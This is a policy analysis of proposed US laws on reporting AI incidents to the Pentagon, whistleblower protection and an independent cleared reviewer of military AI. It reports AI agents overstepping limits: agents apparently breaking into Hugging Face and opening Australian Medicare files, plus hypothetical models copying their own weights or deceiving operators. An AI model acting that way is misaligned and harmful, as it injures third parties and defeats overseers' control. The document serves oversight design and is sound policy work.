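Banks is mainly concerned with spies. In an October letter to Hegseth, he warned that an insider at an AI company could steal model weights or plant a backdoor in a system that troops use. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that he cited a former Google engineer, convicted in January of economic espionage for the benefit of Chinese companies. Banks asked the Pentagon to find out from AI developers how they guard against spies and control employees' access to their most sensitive assets.

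S. 5601 would turn that request into a duty that starts when a company bids for a contract. Companies would describe their staff vetting, access controls and protection against theft in their bids, then certify at least once every 90 days that the description was still accurate. If someone later stole a model, the Pentagon could compare the description with what investigators found.

S. 4656 gives more space to worrying behaviour by the model itself, including deception, evading safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action". The joint bill, S. 5601, kept a version of this category, so it covers both senators' concerns.

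Section 1501 focuses on an incident's effect on a mission. If an AI assistant invented part numbers and a squadron's aircraft stayed grounded for a week, section 1501 would cover the incident as unintended operational harm. S. 4656 probably would not, because nobody stole or tampered with anything. S. 4656 would cover a theft of model weights from a company's own data centre, but section 1501 probably would not, because its programme concerns AI systems "within the Department of Defense". Congress could enact both with little duplication.

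The 72-hour deadline in both Senate bills makes sense for theft, because a company cannot recall stolen weights and the Pentagon may need to act at once. A seven-day deadline suits strange model behaviour, which takes longer to interpret because what looks like deception in a log may turn out to be a software fault.

The division works badly when a model breaks into someone else's system. S. 4656 treats a model's attempt to copy out its own weights as urgent, because it puts the attempt in the same category as theft. But if an agent entered a hospital's network, the deadline for reporting it would ordinarily be seven days, although the hospital would be in as much danger as if a human hacker had broken in. A better rule would base the deadline on the harm and require a report within 72 hours whenever a person or a model has entered an outside system without permission or could still do damage.

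S. 4656 also counts a "materially increased capability" for cyber offence, or for automating AI research, as an incident. A company might therefore have to file an incident report because its development work succeeded. The Pentagon would benefit from early warning of such capabilities, but it should receive that warning through a separate notice. Otherwise, the officials who watch for emergencies will have to separate reports of emergencies from reports of progress.

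### Obliging companies to report and protecting people who do

A company has reasons to keep a failure quiet, and a reporting duty alone may not overcome them. The deadlines in S. 4656 start when a contractor discovers an incident, but Section 5 of the bill does not require contractors to look for incidents. A company that reviews its agents' logs every day will have more to report than one that never checks them, and may appear to be the more dangerous supplier. Drafters could correct this by requiring companies to keep logs and search them regularly for the listed behaviours.

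Section 1501 is partly modelled on safety programmes like those that let pilots report near misses without fear of punishment. The House Armed Services Committee text requires the Secretary to emphasise "non-punitive reporting" and to set up a protected process for service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors. Reporting is mandatory, but the section does not make clear who must comply. The law-firm alert *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* noted this uncertainty.

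The Pentagon may not punish someone "on the basis of that report alone", but according to the alert, this gives contractors less security than they may hope for. The department could still cancel a contract because of the fault the report described. Full immunity would be worse, since a careless contractor could escape the consequences of its mistakes by reporting them first. Congress could instead bar the Pentagon from using the report itself against the contractor but let it act on facts it establishes in other ways.

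The promise also appears to cover only retaliation by the department. If a subcontractor fired an engineer for reporting a dangerous fault, this provision would give the engineer no remedy. The *Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would do more. It would protect AI companies' independent contractors and current and former employees when they disclose security weaknesses, breaches of federal AI law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

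Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, a June 2026 bill on human control of lethal force, would protect government personnel who report misuse of AI, safety concerns or violations of civil liberties. It would also provide confidential and anonymous reporting channels, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

S. 4656 has no such protection for individuals, which weakens its reporting duty because the bill relies on managers to report their own company's failures. If they decide that an incident was too minor to report, the Pentagon is most likely to hear about it from an employee who disagrees. Adding section 1501's protected process to the bill, with a ban on retaliation by contractors as well as by the department, would give that employee a way to report the incident.

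Other proposals would leave reporting to companies' discretion. Jackson's House amendment would have the Pentagon report by July 2028 on the results of its voluntary guidance. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in July, to help AI companies work together against espionage. Companies that warn one another can defend themselves better, but neither measure would alert the Pentagon if a supplier did not report an incident. Banks has also worked on language for the defence bill that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

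### Broad definitions and the contractors' complaint

The law-firm alert calls section 1501's definitions "incredibly broad" and notes that the draft does not define the "harms" it covers. It predicts that companies may become more hesitant to show the government unfinished models if every weakness leads to a report. That would leave testers less time to find faults before troops rely on a model.

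If one in 10,000 of GenAI.mil's 1.5 million daily users met a reportable error each day, the official in charge would receive 150 reports a day, or about 55,000 a year. The number might be higher because Section 1501 also covers near misses, including any operation that "could have resulted in" significant harm in foreseeable circumstances.

Narrowing the definition of an incident would reduce the number of reports, but the programme would miss the small errors that reveal a pattern. Section 1501 partly solves the problem by sorting reports into those that need a response across the department, within one programme or locally. A drafter could set different deadlines for these levels, with prompt individual reports for department-wide incidents and a monthly tally for local ones.

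Only the highest level carries a firm consequence. The department must write a corrective plan and confirm that it has made the plan's fixes "before continued operational use". Neither Senate bill would make the Pentagon stop using a faulty system in this way. But the text requires confirmation only of the fixes "if any", so a plan with no fixes would leave nothing to confirm. An official could also classify a failure as a programme-level problem to keep a popular tool running. Congress could close both gaps by requiring at least one tested fix and having someone outside the programme review the classification.

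The broadest category in S. 4656 is foreign espionage, which covers any "attempts" by a foreign adversary, serious or not, to gain unauthorised access to sensitive information about a model. A large AI company might receive fraudulent emails from foreign hackers every week, and it could be required to file a report within 72 hours for each one it traced to an adversary. Limiting the category to attempts that succeeded or came close would keep the useful reports. S. 5601 avoids much of this burden by asking for "material" incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

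S. 4656 would also give the Pentagon 90 days to issue guidance with examples of covered incidents and factors for judging whether one is serious enough to report. Incidents the guidance left out might still have to be reported. For worrying behaviour, the seven days also start if "a reasonable person" would think the behaviour likely to be material, so a company could not wait for its own lawyers to reach that conclusion. S. 5601 seems weaker on this point because, as Vincent describes it, the seven days start when the company discovers that the issue is material, and an internal review could delay that discovery for weeks.

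### What Congress and the public would learn

Under S. 4656, Congress would hear of a theft within ten days of its discovery and of worrying behaviour within 14, even if everyone used the full time allowed. Section 1501 would be much slower, because it requires one report a year from 2027 to 2031 and sets no date for it. If the Pentagon sent the 2027 report in January and the 2028 report in December, an incident in February 2027 could take 22 months to reach Congress, and might then be reported only as part of a total.

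The yearly report would go to both the armed services committees and the appropriations committees, which write the Pentagon's budget. Under the Senate bills, only the armed services committees would receive the notices. The best arrangement would combine quick notice of serious incidents with a yearly analysis for everyone who decides on funding.

Under S. 4656, the Secretary would send Congress a summary of what happened, the model and environment affected, the likely impact and the response. Congress would not automatically see the contractor's own report. If the committees could request it, they could check whether the summary had left out something embarrassing. None of the three proposals would have companies report directly to Congress. Direct reporting would also have to take account of a White House order on contractors' dealings with Congress.

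The public would learn little from any of them. Section 1501's yearly report must be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, but the Pentagon doesn't have to publish it. A requirement to publish the number of incidents of each type would let the public see whether failures were becoming more common. Those numbers would help a foreign analyst far less than descriptions of individual faults would.

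### Errors to correct in S. 4656

The U.S. Senate text has several mistakes that a reluctant official or contractor could exploit. The most serious is a wrong cross-reference in the duty to notify Congress. Read literally, it means a contractor's report would never start the seven-day deadline. The department's own "discovery" of an incident also starts that deadline, so Congress would have to argue that receiving a report counts as discovery.

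Another error concerns the catch-all category, which covers any incident for which the Secretary decides that "timely notice is necessary". The contract clause would oblige companies to report such incidents, but the bill sets no deadline for reporting them and does not require the Secretary to tell companies what he has decided.

| Provision | Problem | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress, 5(f)(1) | Cites subsection (b), on guidance | Replace "(b)" with "(c)" |
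| Catch-all category, 2(5)(G) | No deadline, and no way for companies to learn of the Secretary's decision | "Not later than 72 hours after the Secretary notifies the contractor" |
| Flaws that could expose weights, 2(5)(A) and (E) | The same flaw has both a 72-hour and a seven-day deadline | State that the shorter deadline applies |
| Seven-day deadline, 5(c)(1)(B) | Runs from discovery of a "behavior", although half the category concerns vulnerabilities | "A behavior or vulnerability" |
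| Worrying behaviour, 2(5)(F) | Excludes behaviour "previously disclosed" to the department | Exclude only incidents already reported |
| Distribution, 5(e) | Covers reports "submitted to the Secretary", but initial reports go to an under secretary | Cover every report under the section, and require distribution within 24 hours |

The distribution error matters because the offices on the list include the NSA's AI security centre and Cyber Command, which might need to respond to a theft. The under secretary who receives the first report also supervises the Pentagon's AI office, so an official responsible for getting AI into use would be the first to hear of a failure.

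Two further provisions could keep details out of the reports. The section does not waive legal privilege, so a company could have its lawyers lead an investigation and then withhold their analysis. It also does not require disclosures that would break classification rules, which might leave an engineer on a tightly restricted programme unable to describe a fault to the under secretary's staff. The guidance should name a recipient with the right clearances for each such programme.

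### Two incidents from 2026 as test cases

S. 4656 was not law when one of OpenAI's agents opened Australian Medicare files in June 2026 or when others broke into Hugging Face in July. Its deadlines would have applied only if the bill had been in force, the Secretary had designated one of OpenAI's models, and the company's Pentagon agreement had contained the reporting clause. Even if Congress had passed the bill on 2 June, the day Gillibrand introduced it, the Pentagon would have had until 31 August to add the clause to existing contracts.

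OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July. The attack would have counted as unauthorised autonomous action, so a report to the Pentagon would have been due by 27 July. If the Pentagon had received it that day, the Secretary would have had until 3 August to notify Congress. The time between the attack and 20 July would not have counted, because the reporting period starts on discovery.

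Another reading of the bill would shorten these deadlines. The 72-hour category includes a model's attempt to gain unauthorised access to systems that contain model weights. Hugging Face hosts other developers' models, so its systems contain weights. On this reading, the report would have been due on 23 July and the notice to Congress by 30 July. OpenAI could have replied that the category covers only the theft of a contractor's own model. The Pentagon could settle the question in advance by including a similar case among the examples in its guidance.

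In August, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had accessed files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. It told the Australian government on 10 September. The table shows the dates that would apply if OpenAI had learned of the access on the first or last day of August. The dates for the notice to Congress assume that the report before it was filed on the last permitted day.

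| | Hugging Face | Medicare, if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Medicare, if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the Pentagon due | 27 July | 8 August | 7 September |
| Notice to Congress due | 3 August | 15 August | 14 September |

OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia, longer than the seven days that S. 4656 would have allowed for telling the Pentagon. The two duties are different, and the bill did not bind OpenAI. The comparison suggests only that a fixed deadline could have required the company to report sooner.

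OpenAI might also have argued that it did not need to report the Medicare incident, because the bill excludes behaviour "previously disclosed" and by August it would already have told the Pentagon that its agents had broken into an outside system. It could have added that the bill covers only behaviour that poses "a significant risk to national security" or to the department, and that opening Australian health files posed no such risk. The bill's wording leaves unclear whether that condition applies to every behaviour on its list or only to the "other behavior" at the end. Congress could specify that any unauthorised entry into an outside system must be reported.

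Meeting every deadline would not have helped the victims directly. The bill would not require OpenAI or the Pentagon to tell Hugging Face which credentials the agents had used, or to tell Australia whose records an agent had opened. The Secretary could pass reports to other federal agencies, but the bill does not mention foreign governments or affected companies. The bill would not make OpenAI suspend the agents, and it does not set its own penalty for late reports. The Pentagon could use its ordinary contract remedies, although it might hesitate to drop a supplier whose model its staff used every day.

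A drafter could require the contractor to notify the owner of any system that a model enters without permission, by the same deadline as the report to the Pentagon. Investigators could ask for a short delay if a warning would alert a foreign attacker. The contractor's report would have to state when it had notified the owner.

S. 4656 also would not have revealed the Medicare access sooner, because it sets no deadline for discovering incidents. Congress could require a company to search its logs for similar cases within 30 days of reporting that a model had entered an outside system. Under that rule, a report on Hugging Face filed on 27 July would have required OpenAI to finish its search by 26 August. OpenAI might then have found the Medicare access earlier, and it would have had to report that access if the definition of an incident no longer excluded behaviour the Pentagon already knew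 about.

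## Choosing an independent reviewer with security clearances

Under the two Senate bills, companies would report incidents to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon would summarise them for Congress. Nobody outside the department could compare those summaries with the model itself. A reviewer with security clearances could do so if Congress gave it enough access and made it hard to silence. Lawyers at the Brennan Center for Justice propose basing the reviewer on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose recent history shows how easily a president can stop such a body from working.

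### The Brennan Center's proposal

In *AI Insight Forum*, Patel (2023), a senior director at the Brennan Center, asked senators to extend the board's remit beyond counterterrorism or create a new body for AI. She argued that privacy and legal reviewers inside the Department of Homeland Security were "easily overruled based on operational concerns". The 2024 Just Security article developed both options in detail.

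The new authority's members would all work full-time. At the privacy board, only the chair works full-time. The other members are paid by the day, and the law limits how many days a year they may work. The proposal suggests that this arrangement may have contributed to high turnover. By 2024, only one member had served a full six-year term, and most had served about three years.

The board's members can already read classified documents, question agency staff, and report a refusal to the head of the agency. The proposal would add an explicit right to see training data, training and testing processes, and the models themselves. Since companies hold much of this material, the authority would also need the board's power to obtain subpoenas through the Attorney General. Each agency would name a senior official to tell the authority about its existing and planned AI systems. If the need for a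 system did not meaningfully outweigh its risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the authority could recommend that the agency stop using it.

The privacy board is too small for this job. In 2023 it had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, who oversees a single department, had $214.9 million. Between its creation in 2007 and the 2024 article, the board published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments, or about one full report every two years. The Pentagon alone has reported hundreds of uses of AI. The article therefore calls for salaries high enough to attract technical experts, and a committee of outside specialists to advise the board's members.

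The proposal is about civil liberties, and a reviewer set up only to protect them could miss a loss of control. For example, a logistics model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside server might not violate anyone's privacy. Congress would need to expand the reviewer's mandate, in words such as "the risk that a system acts without authorisation, deceives its operators or resists their control".

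The reviewer would also need to run the model, because documents can show whose phone records an agency searched but not what an agent does when nobody answers its request for permission. The reviewer's staff should be able to run their own scenarios on the fine-tuned copy in an isolated facility and see the raw logs. They would also need contractors' incident reports, which S. 4656 would distribute only to other government offices. They would have to work faster than the privacy board, because a report that takes two years would describe a model the armed forces had already replaced. A short opinion on the test plan before testing starts, and another on the results, would be more useful.

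One body could review AI systems for both safety and violations of people's rights, but the work differs because a surveillance tool can obey its operators perfectly and still violate people's rights. The body could have two divisions with different specialists that share the same legal right of access, so Congress would not have to secure that right twice.

### What happened to the privacy board

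The board has five seats and needs three members to conduct official business, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Four seats were filled when President Trump took office in January 2025. The White House asked the three Democrats to resign and dismissed them when they did not. That left one part-time member, the Republican Beth Williams, as the privacy organisation EPIC (2025) noted.

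Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Their *Complaint* (2025) pointed out that Congress had moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President, called it independent, and deleted a clause that let the President remove members at his "pleasure". JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered the two men reinstated.

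On 1 July, while the government appealed, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended Walton's order reinstating LeBlanc and Felten in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The judges reasoned that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to limit a president's power of removal, and that the board's statute contains no such language. They also declined to infer a limit, because the board advises and does not decide cases. LeBlanc and Felten warned that the board could not perform its duties without a quorum. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about another agency and had still let dismissals stand during litigation.

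The appeal was then put on hold for a larger case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in that case that Congress cannot protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will. The commission writes binding rules, decides complaints against companies and sues companies, and the majority treated all of these as executive power that belongs to the President. But Chief Justice Roberts did not rule on every kind of body. He noted that an earlier case had distinguished such powers from those "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress in making laws. He also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", though it may not impose them on the President.

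It was still in dispute in November 2026 whether the privacy board falls on the protected side of that line, when a lawyer for LeBlanc and Felten argued the case before a D.C. Circuit panel (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). If a review body can order the Pentagon to stop using a model, a president can almost certainly dismiss its members. If it can only investigate and advise, protection from dismissal may be lawful, but Congress would have to write it into the statute. Giving the existing board an AI mandate without adding that protection would leave its members as exposed to dismissal as before.

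The board continued some of its work. Williams has explained that in October 2024, while it still had a quorum, it adopted a policy that lets staff publish reports as long as one member remains. Under that policy, staff published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on 2 April. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies, and Congress was due to vote on renewing it that month.

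The staff's findings were mostly favourable. The FBI had followed the newest rules on searching for Americans' information 98.5 percent of the time, and such searches had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes how civil-liberties groups questioned whether a report from a one-member board was independent. The figures may well be right, but no member from the other party was there to dispute them. When the board split along party lines over the same programme in 2023, readers could weigh both sides.

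The loss of a quorum in 2025 did stop some of the board's work. According to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, a long-running study of facial recognition at airports could not be issued as a board report. The board had also lacked a quorum before, in at least two periods when a rule against dismissal would not have prevented the lapse. During the Obama administration, the Federation of American Scientists complained that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board", because the President had named only two people to it and the Senate had confirmed neither. The board lost its quorum again in 2017, after its members hurried to finish several classified reports, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

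### The nuclear safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board deals with safety rather than rights, so it is the closer precedent for reviewing the risk of losing control of AI. Congress created it through the FY1989 defence act after concern grew about how well the Energy Department protected workers and the public at nuclear-weapons sites. The Energy Secretary was both "operator and regulator" of those sites (Sosson 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The Pentagon would likewise both operate and regulate its own AI.

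The nuclear board has five civilian members, all experts in nuclear safety, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to one party. The board's technical staff hold security clearances and work inside the weapons complex. The board sends the Energy Secretary recommendations and publishes them, but it cannot close a plant or fine anyone. The Secretary must normally accept or reject each recommendation in writing within 45 days, and must produce a plan for carrying out any that are accepted. If the Secretary rejects one, the board can make it again, and the Secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress.

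This procedure leaves the decision with an accountable official but makes it difficult for that official to leave a recommendation unanswered. It would be easy to apply to AI. For example, a reviewer might recommend that the Pentagon withdraw an agent's access to outside networks until it passed a new test, and the Secretary of Defense would have to agree or explain why not.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviews the buildings and the work at nuclear weapons sites, but Congress excluded the safety of the weapons themselves from its functions. An AI statute would also need to say what its reviewer covers. For example, a reviewer could examine whether a targeting model follows its operators' instructions without judging whether the military should strike the targets it recommends.

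The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also had trouble with access, even though it had worked inside the nuclear weapons complex for decades. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that limited what the board could see and which sites it could enter freely. Congress settled the question in the FY2020 defence act by strengthening the board's legal right of access to facilities, staff and information.

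The same act also weakened the board by barring members, in most cases, from staying past the end of their terms. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) found that only two of the five seats were filled in August 2025. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left in October when his term ended. Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025) reports that Patricia Lee was then the only member.

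The staff kept working, including on their review of a plutonium facility at Los Alamos. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior officials, including the power to require reports from the Energy Department, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*. But after a year without a quorum of three, the board can offer only nonbinding advice, according to GAO findings reported by The Spokesman-Review. Its power to make formal recommendations would therefore have lapsed in January 2026 unless at least two new members had arrived by then. A Secretary could always reject a formal recommendation but had to answer it, which is not required for staff advice.

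### Other candidates

A government testing institute, a private company with cleared staff, and evaluators working inside the AI companies could each do part of the reviewer's job. The table compares them with the two boards, assuming Congress were to extend the boards' model to AI.

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Access to the classified copy | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board like the privacy board | President, with Senate consent | Yes, if the statute names models as well as documents | The agency may ignore the recommendation |
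| Board like the nuclear board | President, with Senate consent | Yes, on the same condition | The Secretary must answer in public |
| Government institute such as CAISI | The administration | With the agency's permission | The agency or developer may choose to act |
| Cleared private evaluator | Usually the agency whose model it tests | Yes, within its contract | The agency decides, and may keep the result |
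| Embedded evaluator | The AI company | No, unless the agency also admits them | The company decides, unless evaluators may report elsewhere |

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is experienced, and its permanent government staff can reuse tests from one model to the next. But its independence as a reviewer would be limited because it belongs to the administration whose agencies it would judge, and officials can change its priorities without asking Congress. It would be well suited to supplying tests to a separate reviewer, which could decide when to use them and whom to tell about the results.

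Private evaluators can offer skills the government struggles to hire, and a federal agency can sponsor them for clearances. But an evaluator that depends on the Pentagon for its next contract has a reason to soften bad news. If the reviewer hired and paid the evaluators instead, they would not risk losing their main customer by writing a harsh report. The Pentagon could still object to a particular firm on security grounds, but it should have to give the reviewer its reasons.

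In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a company. These testers could watch a model during training and internal use, long before the Pentagon received a copy. Some failures happen at that stage, as the Hugging Face break-in did, and a tester who could see the logs might have reported it earlier.

These promises do not cover military use, however. A company can admit testers to its own offices, but only the agency can admit them to a classified network. The company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Congress could make the arrangement more useful by allowing embedded evaluators to report directly to the cleared reviewer any concerns about a model the Pentagon uses, and by barring the company from ending their access for doing so. An internal body such as the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee cannot replace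 any of these reviewers, because its co-chairs help run the department under review.

### Who appoints and dismisses the members

Opponents of protecting members from dismissal can cite the principle behind *Slaughter*, that voters should know whom to blame when officials use power badly. A president who cannot dismiss a reviewer may have to answer for someone he doesn't control. But a reviewer who only advises makes no decision that the President must answer for, because his officials can reject the advice. A drafter should therefore keep the body advisory, expressly limit dismissal to stated causes such as neglect of duty, and add a clause that preserves the rest of the law if a court strikes down that limit.

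Because a court might let the president dismiss the review body's members, the body should be able to keep working after dismissals. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists ways for Congress to limit presidential influence over agencies after the ruling, including quorum rules and supermajority votes. These two rules suit an agency that regulates companies, where the worry is that one party will act alone, but they would harm a watchdog, whose members can protect the public only by speaking. Because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board needed a quorum of three, the White House was able to stop its formal work by dismissing three members.

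A better statute would let a single member issue findings and let members serve until the Senate confirmed their successors. If every seat were empty, the staff would send their test results directly to the congressional committees. Under a one-member rule, however, a president could keep one sympathetic member and dismiss the others. The law could reduce that risk by letting senior career staff publish a dissent alongside the member's findings.

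Congress could instead place the reviewer in its own branch, where it would resemble GAO, whose head the President appoints for a 15-year term but cannot dismiss. Roberts's remark about agencies that assist Congress gives this option some support. But the executive branch controls classified information and may be slower to share it with Congress's investigators than with its own. Congress could tie the Pentagon's money for a model to the reviewer's access, as it has tied other funds to required documents.

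Finding qualified members is also difficult. Lee, the nuclear board's last member, had spent two decades in leadership roles at the Savannah River National Laboratory, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. That laboratory belongs to the department she was overseeing. Most people who understand frontier models have likewise worked for the companies that build them. A board without them couldn't judge the evidence, so the law should require members to sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of cases involving recent employers.

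### Clearances and secret programmes

The executive branch decides who gets a clearance, and American courts rarely overturn its decisions. A president who could not dismiss a reviewer might therefore withdraw the reviewer's clearance instead, which would have the same effect. The statute should require the president to give the intelligence and armed services committees a written reason for the withdrawal, and should let another cleared member or employee take over the reviewer's work at once.

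Some of the Pentagon's most sensitive work is in special access programmes, where an ordinary clearance is not enough and officials approve each reader individually. For certain programmes, the law limits congressional notice to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. Defence officials could rightly argue that a reviewer with access to all such programmes would become one of the most valuable targets for foreign spies.

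The reviewer does not need all of that information in one place, however. Two or three named people could examine each programme inside the agency's own building and leave their notes there. They would need the model, its permissions and a description of its type of task, but rarely the name of a target or the date of an operation. The privacy board's mandate excludes covert operations, but a reviewer assessing loss-of-control risk could test a model before an agency assigned it to one, so the reviewer would not have to learn about the operation.

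The Secretary of Defense should still be able to refuse an AI reviewer access in exceptional cases, but Congress should be told when he does. The same rule already applies when he uses his limited power to stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national-security grounds. Even if he didn't explain a refusal, the congressional committees would at least know where to look.

### Binding or advisory powers

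The privacy board's experience is the best reason to give a reviewer binding powers. In 2023 its majority recommended requiring court approval to search Section 702 data for Americans' information. Tucker reported at the time that a National Security Council spokesperson called the idea "operationally unworkable". Congress renewed the programme without it, according to The Record's *Trump admin tells all Democrats on intelligence oversight board to resign*. An agency that wants a model badly enough could dismiss a warning about the model's behaviour in the same way.

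A veto would let people with no responsibility for a mission keep equipment from its commander. It would also look like executive power, so under *Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss whoever used it. The veto would therefore be a weak check when the President strongly wanted to use the model.

Advice can still change policy when it is public and precise. The *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025) credited the privacy board with a part in ending the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress could give an AI reviewer's advice more weight by tying it to decisions officials already have to make. For example, S. 4656 could bar the senior official from approving a high-consequence use until the reviewer had given an opinion or 30 days had passed, and require the official to respond to the reviewer's recommendations.

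The 30-day deadline would prevent the reviewer from blocking a model by delay, even if it had no members. But to deliver an opinion in that time, the reviewer would need to see the test plan early. Pentagon testers should send the reviewer the plan when they write it, so that disagreements over scenarios or failure rates come up before months of testing.

### Budget and publication

The privacy board spent about $490,000 per employee in 2023. At that rate, a reviewer with 60 staff would cost roughly $30 million a year, though specialists in frontier AI might cost more. Running the tests would add about $5 million, assuming 300 runs on each of 100 model versions at $168 per run, the cost of AISI's hardest cyber exercise. The reviewer's total budget would be less than a tenth of one percent of the $55 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous warfare.

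Even so, 60 people could not examine every AI system in the defence and intelligence agencies. The reviewer would have to choose, and agencies might learn which systems it tended to skip. The reviewer should therefore examine every frontier model that can act on classified networks and a random sample of the other systems. If Congress approved the reviewer's budget for several years at a time, it would be harder for officials to punish an unwelcome finding by cutting its funding.

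Publishing the reviewer's findings again raises the objection that a list of weaknesses helps an enemy. The privacy board must already publish as much of its reports as classification allows, but Just Security notes that critics, including one of the board's members, faulted it for not seeking declassification of a report on XKeyscore, an NSA search tool. Even if the board had to seek declassification, as the article recommends, the agency under review would still decide what the public may read.

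A drafter could have the reviewer publish the information that carries little risk: how many models it examined, how many failed the limits set before testing, what it recommended in general terms, and whether the Secretary accepted those recommendations. Descriptions of the faults would go into a classified annex. Knowing that the Pentagon rejected two of nine recommendations would tell an enemy little, but it would help voters and members of Congress decide what to ask about. The agency should get a fixed period, perhaps 45 days, to object to specific passages on security grounds. The reviewer would then publish everything the agency had not challenged and mark where it had left out passages at the agency's request.

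## Judging whether the proposals can be adopted

In the United States, the annual defence bill is the most likely route to adoption for any of these proposals. Kraus pointed out that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has gone through that bill. Nearly all the AI provisions in the drafts of the FY2026 bill became law, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), and the final act had nearly three times as many AI measures as the one before. That record is encouraging for proposals already in a committee's draft, but it is a poor guide for bills that senators introduced separately and hope to attach later.

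### The FY2027 defence bill up to early December

The House Armed Services Committee published its draft on 26 May, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*, and approved it nine days later. The Senate committee sent its own version to the full Senate on 15 June. In July the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines, according to Williams (2026), *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The close vote is weak evidence about members' views on AI, because the House committee had approved the bill by 44 to 12 and its Democrats were objecting to the size of the budget and to a war with Iran that they called illegal.

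The House would require the Pentagon to report its own AI incidents and would give it a year to update the directive on autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee would write the review of autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. A Secretary could then not drop the testing requirement by reissuing a directive. But the committee's summary does not name the prohibited uses, and a law that copied the existing process unchanged would also keep its waiver.

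Both committees paired these measures with provisions to speed the adoption of AI. The House bill includes a framework for deploying new models rapidly, and the Senate bill orders a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed". Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, judged the House bill friendlier to industry and the Senate's more rigid, with more reporting requirements and limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

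Negotiators had not released a final text by 4 December, so the last column of the table records how far each provision had got.

| Provision | Proposed by | Chamber's bill | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI incidents inside the Pentagon (section 1501) | House Armed Services Committee | House | Kept by the full committee in June; final text awaited |
| One year to update the autonomous-weapons directive | House Armed Services Committee | House | Matters less since NSPM-11 set a 90-day deadline |
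| Review of autonomous weapons and AI written into law | Senate Armed Services Committee | Senate | In the bill sent to the full Senate; final text awaited |
| Security standards for AI agents | Senate Armed Services Committee | Senate | In the bill sent to the full Senate; final text awaited |
| Assessment of whether AI erodes essential fighting skills | Senate Armed Services Committee | Senate | In the bill sent to the full Senate; final text awaited |
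| Guidance on insider threats at AI contractors | Representative Jackson | Offered as a House amendment | Voluntary from the start, so a weak substitute for S. 5601 |
| Incident reports and security certifications from large AI contractors (S. 5601) | Senators Banks and Gillibrand | Neither committee's June bill | Negotiators would have to add it |
| Senior approval for high-consequence AI uses (S. 4656) | Senator Gillibrand | Neither committee's June bill | The Senate's review provision covers some of the same ground |
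| Making the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for threats from artificial general intelligence | With Honor | Submitted to the Senate | Not among the AI provisions in the Senate committee's summary |

Disputes over spending and Iran held up the talks more than AI did. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) named total spending as the hardest dispute, followed closely by how Congress should respond to possible new military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected the defence policy and defence spending bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress does not pass the policy bill before new members take their seats in January, it lapses and the next Congress has to start again.

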